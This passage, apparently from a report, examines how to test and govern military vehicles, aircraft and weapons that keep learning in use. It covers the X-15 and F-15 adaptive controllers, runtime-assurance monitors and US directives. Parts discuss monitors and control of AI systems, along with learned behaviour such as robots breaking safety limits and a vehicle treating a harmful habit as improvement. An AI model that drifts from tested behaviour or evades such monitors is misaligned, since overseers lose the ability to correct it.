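| After learning on mud | 60 | 85 |

Forward transfer is the effect of learning one task on performance in a later task. Practice on gravel raised the mud score from 10 to 30 before the vehicle had trained on mud, a ratio of 3. Backward transfer is the effect on performance in an earlier task. Practice on mud lowered the gravel score from 90 to 60, a ratio of 0.67. Any ratio below 1 means that the new learning lowered the earlier task's score. Retention, which the programme calls performance maintenance, compares the score on a task just after the system learned it with its scores in later evaluations. For gravel it is minus 30 points,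 which counts as forgetting. Other measures in the set compare the system's score and speed of learning with those of a system trained on one task alone.

Averages of these measures can mislead a buyer. If a vehicle gains 30 points on mud and loses 30 on ice, its average change is zero, although it may no longer be safe in winter. Evaluators would have to report each task separately, and they can detect forgetting only on tasks they retest.

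A system can also lose its ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave a network a long series of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of object in photographs. They scored it only on the current task, so forgetting earlier tasks could not lower its score. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler model with no hidden layers. They found a similar decline in a simulated four-legged robot when they kept changing the friction of the ground. Continually resetting a tiny fraction of the network's least useful units preserved its ability to learn.

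A military vehicle might therefore adapt well throughout a short trial but poorly after a year in service. Retention scores would not reveal the problem, because the vehicle could still retain everything it had learned. A tester would have to give a heavily used copy and a fresh one the same new task and compare how well they learn it.

Newer experiments by Tomilin and colleagues show how hard it is to predict whether earlier learning will help. They gave some robots easier versions of a task before the hardest one. This improved results for nearly all the methods on a reaching task but for none on a navigation task. They also trained robots without a safety limit and added one afterwards. On the reaching task, the robots then broke the limit under all but one of the methods tested this way. A developer who adds safety rules to an already capable machine cannot assume it will learn to follow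 them.

The same team recorded violations during learning as well as at the end. On one task, a simulated humanoid had to keep below a speed limit, and every method they tracked finished within the permitted number of violations. All but one had exceeded that number during learning, and one method's average excess was larger than the allowance itself. In a simulator only the final version matters, because the earlier ones are never used outside it, but a vehicle that learns in use would break the limit on a real road.

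### An outside evaluation of a self-adapting robot

In most of these experiments, developers tested their own systems. Jamshidi, Cámara and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Meets Quantitative Planning*, had theirs tested by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works mainly for the US Department of Defense. The system was a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled indoor robot, which had to visit a series of places on a limited battery. Before each mission, it learned from sample measurements how much power its possible configurations used. During the mission, it could change its route, speed or sensors if it met an obstacle or its battery suddenly drained. It was a learning system in the sense used here, but during the mission it only changed its plans and did not learn.

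Each test consisted of three runs. In the first, a robot with simple fixed rules carried out the mission undisturbed. In the second, the same robot faced an obstacle or a loss of battery charge. In the third, the adaptive robot faced the same disturbance. The evaluators compared the second and third runs to see whether adaptation had kept the mission from failing.

Lincoln Laboratory ran more than 280 sets, and only 120 were valid. A set was invalid if the simple robot failed even without a disturbance, since the mission might then have been impossible. It was also invalid if the simple robot completed the mission despite the disturbance, because there was then no failure to recover from. Software errors and missing or damaged records ruled out other sets.

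Most of the obstacle tests produced usable results, because the evaluators placed obstacles where the robot was almost certain to meet them and made sure that another route existed. In about 18% of cases, the adaptive robot completed more tasks than the simple one, but not all of them. It completed fewer than the simple one in about 9%, and finished the mission in most of the rest. The battery tests were harder to design, because a large loss of charge would stop any robot and a small one would not stop even the simple robot. Few of the battery test sets were valid, and the adaptive robot passed most of those.

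The validity rules suit testing whether adaptation can rescue a failing mission, but they leave out some of the harm it might do. If the simple robot coped with a disturbance and the adaptive one then failed, the set counted as invalid, not as a failure. The 9% therefore excludes every case in which adaptation ruined a mission that simple rules would have completed. A buyer would also want to know how often that happened, since a simple robot could probably manage most missions.

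The evaluation was still more independent than most laboratory work. Lincoln Laboratory chose the tests, ran them on its own computers and reported directly to DARPA, which funded the project, without intervention from the developers. However, the developers had supplied the simulator and the interface through which the evaluators controlled the robot. The experience also gives some idea of how much effort outside checking takes. More than half of the sets run in the simulator were unusable. A failed run there uses only computer time, but on a test range each set would have taken three real missions.

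### From the laboratory to combat

To estimate a failure rate, testers have to decide how often each situation should come up. With NADE, they can base these frequencies on extensive records of how people drive. Weng and colleagues had no such records for their walking robot, so they chose a range of commands themselves and left the search for a more representative mix to future work. The frequencies are even harder to set for combat, because the enemy influences which situations arise and can change them after seeing how a vehicle reacts. A failure rate measured for one mix of situations may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate in the next month of fighting.

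Engineers can prepare a system for variation that they foresee. Haridevan and colleagues trained simulated drones to balance a pendulum and then varied the drones' mass, inertia and motor response by up to 10%. A network trained on a single fixed drone scored 440, and one trained on varied drones scored 643. Engineers could also train a system on known kinds of jamming or camouflage, but not on methods that the enemy has yet to reveal.

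Drones in the laboratory also get help that they would not have on a battlefield. The same team flew a real drone along nine different paths with a frozen network, and its average position error was 20 cm. A motion-capture system sent the drone its position 120 times a second, and its top speed averaged only 0.7 metres per second. In combat, a drone would have to work out its position from its own sensors or from satellite signals, which an enemy can jam.

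None of these experiments included an opponent trying to influence what the machine learned. An opponent who noticed that a vehicle avoids any road where it has got stuck could block a safe road a few times, clear it, and wait for the vehicle on the other road.

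## Flight trials of controllers that adapted in the air

By the late 1950s, engineers were flying aircraft that adjusted their own controls. The fullest public records come from the X-15 rocket plane and a modified NASA F-15 fighter. Both had pilots on board, which makes the results harder to interpret because a pilot also learns from one run to the next. Uncrewed trials avoid that problem, but much less about them is public.

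### How the X-15 set its own controls

A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet. The plane climbed under rocket power, once to 354,200 feet, and glided back to land. At the top of the climb, the air was so thin that moving the tail had almost no effect. As the plane fell into thicker air, the effect of the same movement quickly became strong.

Two of the three X-15s let the pilot choose how strongly the controls reacted. The third had an adaptive controller, which NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes. The pilot's stick set a desired rate of rotation, and the controller moved the tail to reduce the difference between that rate and the measured one. A number called the gain determined how far the tail moved for a given difference. With a gain of 0.3, for example, a difference of 10 degrees per second moved the tail by 3 degrees.

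The controller found the right gain without measuring the air. It raised the gain until the controls began a small, rapid oscillation, a sign that they were close to instability. A circuit called the gain changer then held the gain at a level that kept the oscillation below a preset size. This was a learning system in the sense used here, although it learned only three numbers, one for each axis of rotation. Engineers set a minimum and maximum for each gain and added monitors to switch off faulty channels.

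The aircraft made 65 flights with this controller from December 1961. Instruments recorded its motion, control positions and gains, and pilots rated how well it handled. The gain differed from its intended value most of the time. During descent, slack in the control linkage delayed the oscillation that should have lowered the gain, so it stayed too high. Turbulence, electrical noise and vigorous flying often pushed it too low.

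The pilots usually noticed none of this. They rated the aircraft about as highly as the other two X-15s in most phases of flight, and preferred it outside the atmosphere and during re-entry. Its handling stayed the same when engineers added pods to the wingtips or coated one side of the tail with half an inch of heat-resistant material. The handling was therefore more repeatable than the gains that produced it. That was useful to the pilots, but it also meant they could rate the aircraft highly while a gain was far from its proper value.

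### The accident of 15 November 1967

The controller's 65th flight closely resembled the aircraft's previous two flights. One difference was a motor-driven probe in the right wingtip pod, which had never operated on a high-altitude flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs what happened second by second.

Starting one minute after release, electric arcs from the probe's motor disturbed the aircraft's power supply for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on, and the pilot, Major Michael Adams, reported losing the dampers that steadied the aircraft in pitch and roll. The nose was drifting to the right. Adams switched to manual control of the small thrusters that turned the plane in thin air, but did not correct the drift, probably because he misread a display that had two modes. At 10:34:01 he reported that he was in a spin.

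The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, upside down and in a steep dive. Seven seconds later the adaptive controller began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams was killed.

The gain changer could lower the gain only if it detected the rapid oscillation. NASA's engineers found that large commands could drive the electronics to their limits and hide the oscillation, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. The machinery that moved the tail could not keep up, and the delay sustained the oscillation. The X-15 also used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so a full pitch command could leave no tail movement for controlling roll. NASA concluded that the loss of control let the aircraft's violent motions continue until they broke it up. Barshi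 and colleagues attribute the break-up more directly to the loads from the oscillating surfaces.

Engineers already knew that the controller tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Simulator work had shown early on that the tail could not follow large commands, and NASA records two flights on which the plane briefly became uncontrollable in roll. Earlier flights had not shown how the controller would behave after a spin at very high speed, because no X-15 pilot had been in one. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr et al., 2014) describes the spin on that flight as the only such loss of control by a lone pilot returning from high altitude at hypersonic speed.

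The accident had other causes besides the controller. Managers had not required tests of the probe under flight conditions because they did not class it as flight-critical. Barshi and colleagues judge that Adams would very likely have survived if ground control had called off the mission when the warnings appeared. They also think he could probably have prevented the oscillation by switching off the adaptive controller when he took manual control.

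The aircraft was not lost in any of the 64 flights. Even if these had been identical, independent tests, that record would only have put the chance of a loss below about 4.6% per flight, or one in 22, with 95% confidence. The flights averaged 12 minutes each, for a total of about 13 hours of free flight. NASA also reported that only two lasting equipment failures had affected the controller's performance in the whole programme, but that count excludes any instability that occurred with every part working, which was possible with this controller.

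### Two flights of the X-36

The X-36 was a remotely piloted, 28%-scale model of a tailless fighter. It completed 31 research flights in 1997 with an ordinary controller. According to NASA, the Air Force Research Laboratory then paid Boeing to fly it with a neural network that could compensate for damaged or jammed control surfaces. The aircraft flew twice with the network in December 1998, and NASA reports that these flights proved the approach viable.

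The two flights prove only that the method worked at least once outside a simulator. They provide almost no evidence of how often it would work, because two successes in two flights are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%, by the same calculation as for the X-15. A third flight with the same simulated damage would have begun to show whether the network learned the same correction each time. NASA's summary gives neither the limits on the network nor the corrections it learned.

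### The F-15 and its 23 learned numbers

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project used a crewed, heavily modified F-15. FlightGlobal reported that the aircraft made 15 flights in four weeks in 1999, using a network that had learned the aircraft's aerodynamics beforehand. NASA (2002) planned to repeat several of those tests three years later, partly to calibrate new instruments. This is one of the few deliberate repeats in the public record of these trials, but it was not a strict test of repeatability because the instruments had changed.

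The trials of 2006 let the network learn in the air. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, describe a conventional controller with three small networks added to it, one each for roll, pitch and yaw. Together the networks had 23 adjustable weights, which multiplied signals such as the pilot's commands and the aircraft's errors. Eighty times a second, an update rule changed each weight w:

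change in w = −G × (e × b + L × |e| × w) × time step

Here e is the correction the controller is already making for an error in the aircraft's motion, and b is the signal that the weight multiplies. G sets the speed of learning. The first term adjusts the weight to reduce the error, and the second pulls the weight back towards zero so that it does not grow without limit.

The engineers restricted this learning by capping the size of each weight and excluding errors inside a "dead zone", so that the network did not constantly adjust to trivial errors. They set the zones 20% wider than the errors of a healthy aircraft in the simulator. A separate monitor allowed small, fast corrections and large, slow ones, but it slowed any large, fast correction and switched the experimental system off if the correction persisted. The pilots also kept to manoeuvres that the engineers expected to put no more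 than 70% of the permitted load on the airframe.

For one set of tests, the flight computer locked the left half of the movable tailplane. A pilot then held formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The ratings for fine control, published by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, were as follows:

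| Tailplane locked at | Pilot | Learning off | Learning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| Normal position | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees away | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees away | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot A's two ratings in the first row show how hard it was to repeat a result. Both are for the same failure with the network switched off, but the pilot had practised more by the second. An equipment fault had ended the first flight before the test with learning on. If that test had gone ahead and also scored 3, an improvement that came from practice would probably have been credited to the network. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who fly only the severe failures, without getting used to milder ones first.

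Pilot B's ratings showed a fault in the learning. The three failures should have felt almost the same, but with the network on, Pilot B fell into a side-to-side oscillation in only two of them. Pilot A did not have this problem when flying in formation. The network had learned from each pilot's flying and ended up with different weights for each.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found the cause by freezing the weights recorded at the end of each task and testing them in a mathematical model of the aircraft. In one of the two bad cases, a pitch weight of 0.33 was distorting the aircraft's response in roll. Setting it to zero removed the distortion but increased an unwanted pitching motion. Moving a roll weight from −0.15 to −0.5 solved the problem without any obvious drawback. The network had not made that change itself because, even during the oscillation, the roll errors stayed inside the dead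 zone, which was meant to prevent harmful learning.

Pilot B's rating changed during a harder task, tracking a turning aircraft through a gunsight. The team also tried manoeuvres designed to train the network before this task. Bomben and colleagues report that Pilot A's rating for getting onto the target afterwards improved from 4 to 3 with the tailplane 4 degrees out, but worsened from 3 to 5 with it 2 degrees out. The network's recent experience or chance could explain these changes, and single runs are not enough to tell which.

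The network did better when engineers made the aircraft less stable by altering the signals to the canards, the small surfaces ahead of its wings. But with the tailplane locked in its normal position, the average rating for fine control worsened from 4 without learning to 5 with it. Burken, Hanson and colleagues note in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that a definitive rating would need more data. They simplified the dead zones and removed an input that rose and fell with the error the network was learning from, because that input had made some weights grow too fast. In flight, the new version handled tailplane failures significantly better than either the old one or no learning at all. The ratings in the table are for the old version, which NASA has since replaced.

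### Safety equipment for live tests

The F-15's monitor protected a crew, but a small uncrewed aircraft mainly endangers people on the ground and other aircraft. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) describes a system called TACE, whose "Watchdog" program runs on board. The test director sets limits before take-off. If the aircraft breaks one, the Watchdog takes control from the software under test and sends its own commands to the autopilot.

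At Edwards Air Force Base, the team put the Watchdog on a separate processor so a fault in the autonomy software could not disable it. In one test, two aircraft searched together for a simulated ground vehicle. When one found it, the other flew over to help and came too close, so the Watchdog sent them to separate holding areas. The ten tests also covered lost radio links, steep banking and forbidden airspace.

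Here, runtime assurance serves as test equipment, which reduces the risk of flying software whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. But once the Watchdog intervenes, the test no longer shows what the software would have done next. A report that counts only completed missions could hide many interventions, so a buyer needs to know how often they happened and why.

DARPA's CODE programme, which tested teams of uncrewed aircraft, used related equipment to simulate an enemy. *The DARPA CODE White Force Network* (Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim, 2017) describes how the equipment imitated jamming during real flights. It blocked radio messages to any aircraft within range of an imaginary jammer. To imitate the loss of satellite navigation, it added a growing error to the aircraft's estimate of its position.

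Simulated jamming should be easier to repeat than real jamming, because a team can record exactly what it fed into the software. A second team would need those records, including the random position errors, to give a learning aircraft the same experience. The planned method for adding imaginary targets inserts them after the aircraft's recognition software has processed the sensor data, so it tests how the aircraft responds to a target but not whether it can recognise one.

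### Machine-learned pilots and uncrewed fighters

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental software. From December 2022, software trained by machine learning in simulation flew it for DARPA, with human safety pilots on board. In September 2023 the aircraft took part in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Engineers revised the software between flights, and DARPA counted more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights.

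The 21 flights are good evidence that a team can revise such software quickly and still fly it safely with a human ready to take over. But the team tested a series of versions, so the final version flew fewer than 21 times, and an uncrewed aircraft would have no safety pilot.

Two prototype uncrewed fighters for the US Air Force, the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. In February 2026 the Air Force reported fitting them with mission software from two suppliers through a common interface. The interface makes it easier to change an aircraft's behaviour without modifying the aircraft. Public accounts of these trials describe software that engineers install before a flight, not software that learns in the air.

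### What an outsider could redo

The older, crewed trials are much easier to check than the recent ones.

| Aircraft | What changed, and when | Main public data | What an outsider could redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-15 (crewed) | Three gains, in flight | Controller design, graphs of the gains, accident timeline | A simulation of the accident |
| X-36 (uncrewed) | Neural network, in flight | Number of flights and NASA's verdict | Very little |
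| F-15 (crewed) | 23 weights, in flight | Update rule, pilot ratings, graphs, main weights for one bad case | The comparison of ratings and, with a model of the aircraft, the analysis of that case |
| X-62A (crewed) | Machine-learned pilots, between flights | Number of flights, amount of software changed, video | Very little; DARPA has not said who won the dogfights |
| YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A (uncrewed) | Mission software, between flights | Dates and general descriptions | Very little |

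Three researchers outside NASA, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, built a model of the X-15 and its controller and reproduced the circumstances that led to the accident (*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*). Their result supports NASA's explanation, although a simulation made with knowledge of the outcome cannot rule out other causes.

The F-15 papers do not contain enough to replay the learning itself, which would require the experience log. But the learned state was only 23 numbers, so NASA could have printed a full snapshot for every test on a single page.

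The F-15 flights also showed where the simulator was wrong. The canard failures were milder than it had predicted. With the tailplane locked, the aircraft's nodding motion died away more slowly in flight, with a damping of 0.43 against 0.50 to 0.72 in three simulator runs. Engineers can use a few such flights to correct a simulator, then run the saved weights through it thousands of times at little cost. The corrections hold only near the conditions flown, and the F-15's handling tests were flown at a single speed and altitude.

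## What official test guidance and law require when a system changes

NASA's engineers could decide for themselves whether an earlier F-15 result still held, but written rules govern that decision for US weapons. The main one is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets by themselves once someone activates them, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has chosen. It doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, so it would apply to the vehicle that avoids brown ground only if that vehicle carried a weapon. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook recommends the same principles for unarmed systems, but it is not binding.

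### The retesting rule

Once a weapon has been through its initial operational testing, the directive requires that "any further changes to the system will undergo appropriate V&V and T&E" (verification and validation, and test and evaluation). This is to ensure that critical safety features "have not been degraded". The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation decides how the rule applies to each system.

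The rule does not mention machine learning. The Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for members of Congress, gives it as its own example of a change that would send a weapon back for testing. That reading is reasonable because the words "any further changes" cover changes made by people or by the system itself. Testers would still have to decide when a learning system has changed enough to require retesting.

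The directive deals with system changes mainly through the "operating state", which the Department of Defense defines as a variable or vector that reflects the status of the system. Testers must look for new operating states after a change, and the director can order extra tests of each one. The learned weights of a neural network are a vector, or list of numbers, so the definition, read literally, makes every update a new operating state. The networks on the F-15 updated 80 times a second, which would have produced 4,800 new states a minute.

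Engineers more often use the term for modes such as searching, tracking or returning to base. That meaning fits the directive better, because the directive also refers to a table of which states can follow which. But the vehicle that avoids brown ground has the same modes as before, in the same order, so a tester who looked only for new modes would miss the change. The directive also instructs testers to identify "other relevant changes", and most changes in a learning system would fall under that phrase.

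Even a tester who noticed the detour might not have to do much about it, because the rule protects critical safety features and a late arrival that leaves them intact does not violate it. The delay would still matter to a commander who relied on the old arrival time.

Unless an autonomous weapon belongs to an exempt category, two Department of Defense under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs fresh approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the original approval no longer covers it. The department's guidebook describes systems with online learning as able to modify their own algorithm while deployed. Together, the approval rules and the guidebook imply that a weapon could change enough through learning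 in use to need fresh approval.

Neither document gives a figure for "substantially". The second approval must also come before fielding, but a weapon that learns in use is already in the field. To comply, a commander would presumably have to withdraw the weapon, or return it to an approved snapshot and switch off the learning, until the officials had decided. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

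Earlier test evidence can also stop applying when an unchanged system is used in a new way. The guidebook's example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which aircrews later learned to use against moving vehicles. If an autonomous weapon were similarly turned to new targets, the directive could require a new senior review even though no engineer had changed the software. The rule works well in this case because commanders know when they have changed how a weapon is used.

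The directive also requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy on new data, and to show before fielding that this is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible because it shortens the time a fault remains dangerous. But each correction makes some earlier test results out of date, and the directive sets no minimum amount of retesting afterwards.

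### Monitoring after delivery

Retesting depends on somebody noticing the change. The Department of Defense requires the service that owns a weapon to monitor it for changes in its design or operating environment that call for more tests. Before fielding, the senior reviewers must also check that a system is in place to monitor changes in operating environment, data inputs and use. Neither requirement mentions what the weapon has learned. Monitoring the inputs would give some warning, since unfamiliar inputs often lead to new learning, but it would not show what the weapon had learned from them.

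There is some evidence that programmes do not always plan for monitoring. GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects for a report published in October 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. The division that teaches programme staff about the department's AI principles had authority to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three posts by February 2026.

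With only ten projects, even a random sample in which three had the problem would be consistent with a rate anywhere from 7% to 65% across all the projects, and GAO did not pick these at random. Some were also at an early stage, and the survey included surveillance and decision-making tools that may not count as weapons under the directive. The result is still worrying for learning systems, because they can change after testing, while an ordinary truck stays much the same even if nobody monitors it for a while.

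The clearest official reference to systems that learn in use is in the 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which has no legal force. Fifty-eight countries have endorsed it, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not Russia, China, India or Iran. As the Department of Defense summarises it, states should make sure that self-learning or continuously updating military systems keep their critical safety features, through processes such as monitoring. This is nearly the same standard as the directive's, except that it names learning systems.

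### An update without a public text

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new version of the directive. No new version appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. The memorandum also requires a review of the directive every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. An annual review would let the drafters add a rule on learning fairly soon.

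The memorandum gives some idea of what they might add. It calls for AI systems that are "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. It also directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can materially modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This clause is probably aimed at suppliers who change or switch off a product, but it could also cover an enemy who deliberately teaches a vehicle to avoid a safe road. It would not cover a vehicle that picks up a bad habit by itself, because no company or adversary would have made the change.

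The White House also ordered standard methods for testing and verifying national security AI within 120 days, by 3 October. Officials were to write them "at appropriate classification levels" and submit them for review before publication, where publication was appropriate. The methods for deciding whether a changed system needs new tests may therefore be partly secret.

The think tank CSIS wants the new directive to define autonomous weapons more broadly. Most people read the current definition as covering the drone or missile that delivers the force. CSIS argues that software that selects targets and assigns weapons meets the same definition and should come under the same rules. This would be a large change for testers because the retesting rule would then plainly apply to targeting software, and a new version of that software might alter how hundreds of drones behave without any change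 on board.

### What the guidebook recommends

The Department of Defense's guidebook deals with learning systems more directly than the directive does. It warns that as the learning algorithm adapts, test results give "only a snapshot of system performance and trustworthiness". Here "snapshot" means a description of one moment, not a stored copy. The guidance for testers also includes evaluating how well the system adapts during operation, so the learning process itself is tested, much as it was in the laboratory experiments on retention and loss of plasticity.

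It lists nine methods that can help. The right-hand column applies each of them to the vehicle that avoids brown ground.

| Method | What it could add |
|---|---|
| Continuous testing | Route trials at regular intervals, which catch the detour soon after it begins |
| Assurance cases | A written argument from evidence to claims, which shows which claims depend on the old route |
| Live, virtual and constructive testing | Trials that combine real vehicles, people in simulators and simulated forces, to cover more kinds of brown ground |
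| AI model testing | Separate tests of the decision software on pictures of brown surfaces |
| Adversarial testing | Deliberate attempts to teach the vehicle a bad habit |
| Post-acceptance testing | Trials after the armed forces have taken delivery |
| Cognitive instrumentation | Records of what the vehicle perceived and how it chose its route |
| Runtime assurance | A monitor that enforces fixed limits while the vehicle learns |
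| Measures of human-autonomy team performance | Evidence of whether the crew notices the detour and allows for it |

Most of these methods help testers find or understand a change. Only runtime assurance directly limits the harm a change can do before anyone finds it, and it would not stop a harmless-looking detour. The list has no separate entry for freezing the learning or saving snapshots, although both would make several of the nine methods easier to use. A post-acceptance trial of a vehicle in the field is much more informative if the team can also run the snapshot from the original trial over the same ground on the same day.

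The guidebook covers the risks of caution too. Its list of the risks of poor testing includes slow or outdated procedures that delay useful learning systems, and the loss of an advantage if a force leaves out learning that would have helped it. An enemy can study a machine that always responds in the same way. This argument is fair, and it explains why the department has not banned online learning. But a programme manager can also quote the guidebook in favour of less testing as well as more.

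The Department of Defense adds that learning is harder to test when the system depends heavily on the learning component, when its inputs vary a great deal, and when testers cannot easily rerun old tests to measure drift. All three conditions likely apply to a combat vehicle on rough ground.

### Licences that expire

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that advises the Pentagon, put forward a more radical scheme in 2016. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, by David Tate and colleagues, proposed licensing adaptive machines somewhat as people are licensed to do certain jobs. Each licence would cover only certain missions and conditions. Testers would judge the machine against an independent standard of correct behaviour, and it would have to pass again at intervals to keep its licence.

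The vehicle from the guidebook might get a licence to carry supplies by day on dry roads. A commander who wanted to use it at night or in snow would need another licence, backed by tests in those conditions. Armies already treat drivers and pilots in much the same way, and limited licences avoid the impossible task of proving that a machine will behave well everywhere.

Testers need a standard from outside the learning process, such as how quickly and safely a good driver would cover the same ground, because a learning system has its own measure of success. If the vehicle learns from whether it gets stuck, avoiding every brown surface counts as an improvement because it never gets stuck again. Testers who used the same measure would also count this as an improvement.

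How often to renew a licence depends on how fast the machine can change. Suppose the failure rate can rise by at most 0.01 percentage points per run, as in the earlier calculation, and the army will accept a rate of up to 5%. After 244 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the rate is about 2.4%, and it reaches 5% about 250 runs later. The army would therefore need roughly one test run for every working run, which amounts to constant testing. If the rate can rise only a tenth as fast, 300 test runs without a failure are enough for nearly 3,900 working runs, so licensing is practical for machines that learn slowly.

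These calculations also suggest that licences should expire after a set amount of experience rather than a set time. A vehicle learns nothing in storage, but it may change more in a week on a new continent than in the previous year.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reached a similar position in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* by reviewing 240 documented test practices for their assumptions about the system being tested. The paper covers command software in which AI agents gather intelligence, use other programs and offer plans to commanders. In June 2026 the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, launched a system of this kind, Agent Network, and promised rigorous testing and oversight for it.

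Richard and colleagues found eight assumptions and conclude that AI agents weaken all of them. Three concern whether testers can describe the system in advance: its possible behaviour has limits, they can specify its inputs, and it connects to a fixed set of other systems. Three more concern stability: the system behaves the same way when conditions repeat, old evidence still applies, and the system's objectives do not change. The seventh is that a system made of sound parts is itself sound, and the eighth is that people can supervise the system.

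Evidence currency bears most directly on a learning vehicle. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that keeps what it has seen as a different test article from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change. Most military procedures begin with such a declaration, for example when an engineer installs version 2.4. When an agent changes by learning, no procedure begins, and the old test report stays on file and still appears valid.

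Their other main point is that a case for fielding a system can fail in the argument that links its claims to its evidence. The claims may be clear and the test results accurate, but the argument fails if the fielded system no longer matches the tested one. A programme can therefore complete every planned test and still have little reason to trust the system in use. The recorded time for the vehicle's ten-kilometre route is a small example.

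Richard and colleagues do not think broad claims about such systems can be supported at present. If the methods mature, they think narrower claims can be, such as that the system behaves correctly within a bounded mission or that its results vary by a known amount from run to run. Some of the evidence would have to come from service, so officials would have to keep deciding whether to field the system. Where officials cannot get evidence, they would set conditions under which the old evidence expires and name a person responsible for acting when it does. For the vehicle, a result might expire after 250 runs, at the first snowfall, or when the average detour grows by a tenth.

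The review is a limited guide to vehicles because it is based on written practices and expert interviews, and the group did not test a system. It mostly covers changes in stored memory, such as notes and databases, and leaves out older kinds of machine learning. That makes it more relevant to a vehicle that marks fallen branches on a map than to one that adjusts the weights in its network. In one respect, a vehicle is also easier to check than a system that advises a commander, because an outsider can measure whether the vehicle reached the right place, while people may disagree for years about whether the advice was good.

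### When learning makes a new weapon

A weapon that changes may need another legal review as well as more testing. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether the use of a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but the Department of Defense's directive requires legal reviews of the "intended acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

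The word "intended" is ambiguous when applied to a weapon that learns. Officials intended the weapon to learn, but not to acquire the particular habit it did. A strict reader could conclude that the habit needs no review. On a broader reading, officials approved the learning and are responsible for the results, so the original review should have covered the range of things the weapon might learn.

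*Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons* (Assaad and McFarland, 2023) addresses this problem. In situ learning, also called online learning, can change the behaviour that reviewers approved. Legal review would never end if every change created a new weapon, but if no change did, a state could get approval for a harmless version and let it turn into something else.

The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to weapons reviews offers a possible threshold, calling for a review when a modification alters a weapon's function. That works for a surveillance drone that gains a missile, but less well for learning, because a weapon can keep its function and get worse at it. Suppose reviewers approved an anti-vehicle weapon that mistook a civilian lorry for a military one in 0.2% of trials, and after six months of learning it does so in 2%. Its function, warhead and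 software number are the same, but the lower error rate was one of the reasons for thinking that soldiers could use it lawfully.

A threshold based on performance would catch this, provided somebody measures performance. To rule out an error rate of 2% with 95% confidence, testers would need 149 trials with civilian lorries and no mistakes. Even a weapon that was still as good as when it was approved would have about a one in four chance of making a mistake in those trials, and the testers would then have to run more. They would also have to repeat the trials for buses, tractors and ambulances, and repeat them all after the weapon had learned more.

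Not every change needs legal review. The vehicle's tendency to avoid brown ground affects its route but probably not whether it is lawful, whereas a change in what it treats as a target almost certainly does affect its lawfulness. States could therefore let a weapon learn about navigation, fuel and weather while they freeze the part that recognises targets. This is probably the most workable answer for now, but it depends on engineers being able to separate target recognition from the functions that keep learning, which is difficult if a single network handles both.

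A weapons review is only one of several legal safeguards, and some would say this makes the problem smaller than it looks. Commanders must take precautions in every attack, whatever the reviewers concluded years before. Soldiers also learn in the field without anyone reviewing them as new weapons. That comparison has some force, but a commander can ask a soldier what happened last week and watch for signs of bad judgement. With a learning weapon, the commander usually has only an out-of-date test report to go by.

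### A memo against repeat reviews

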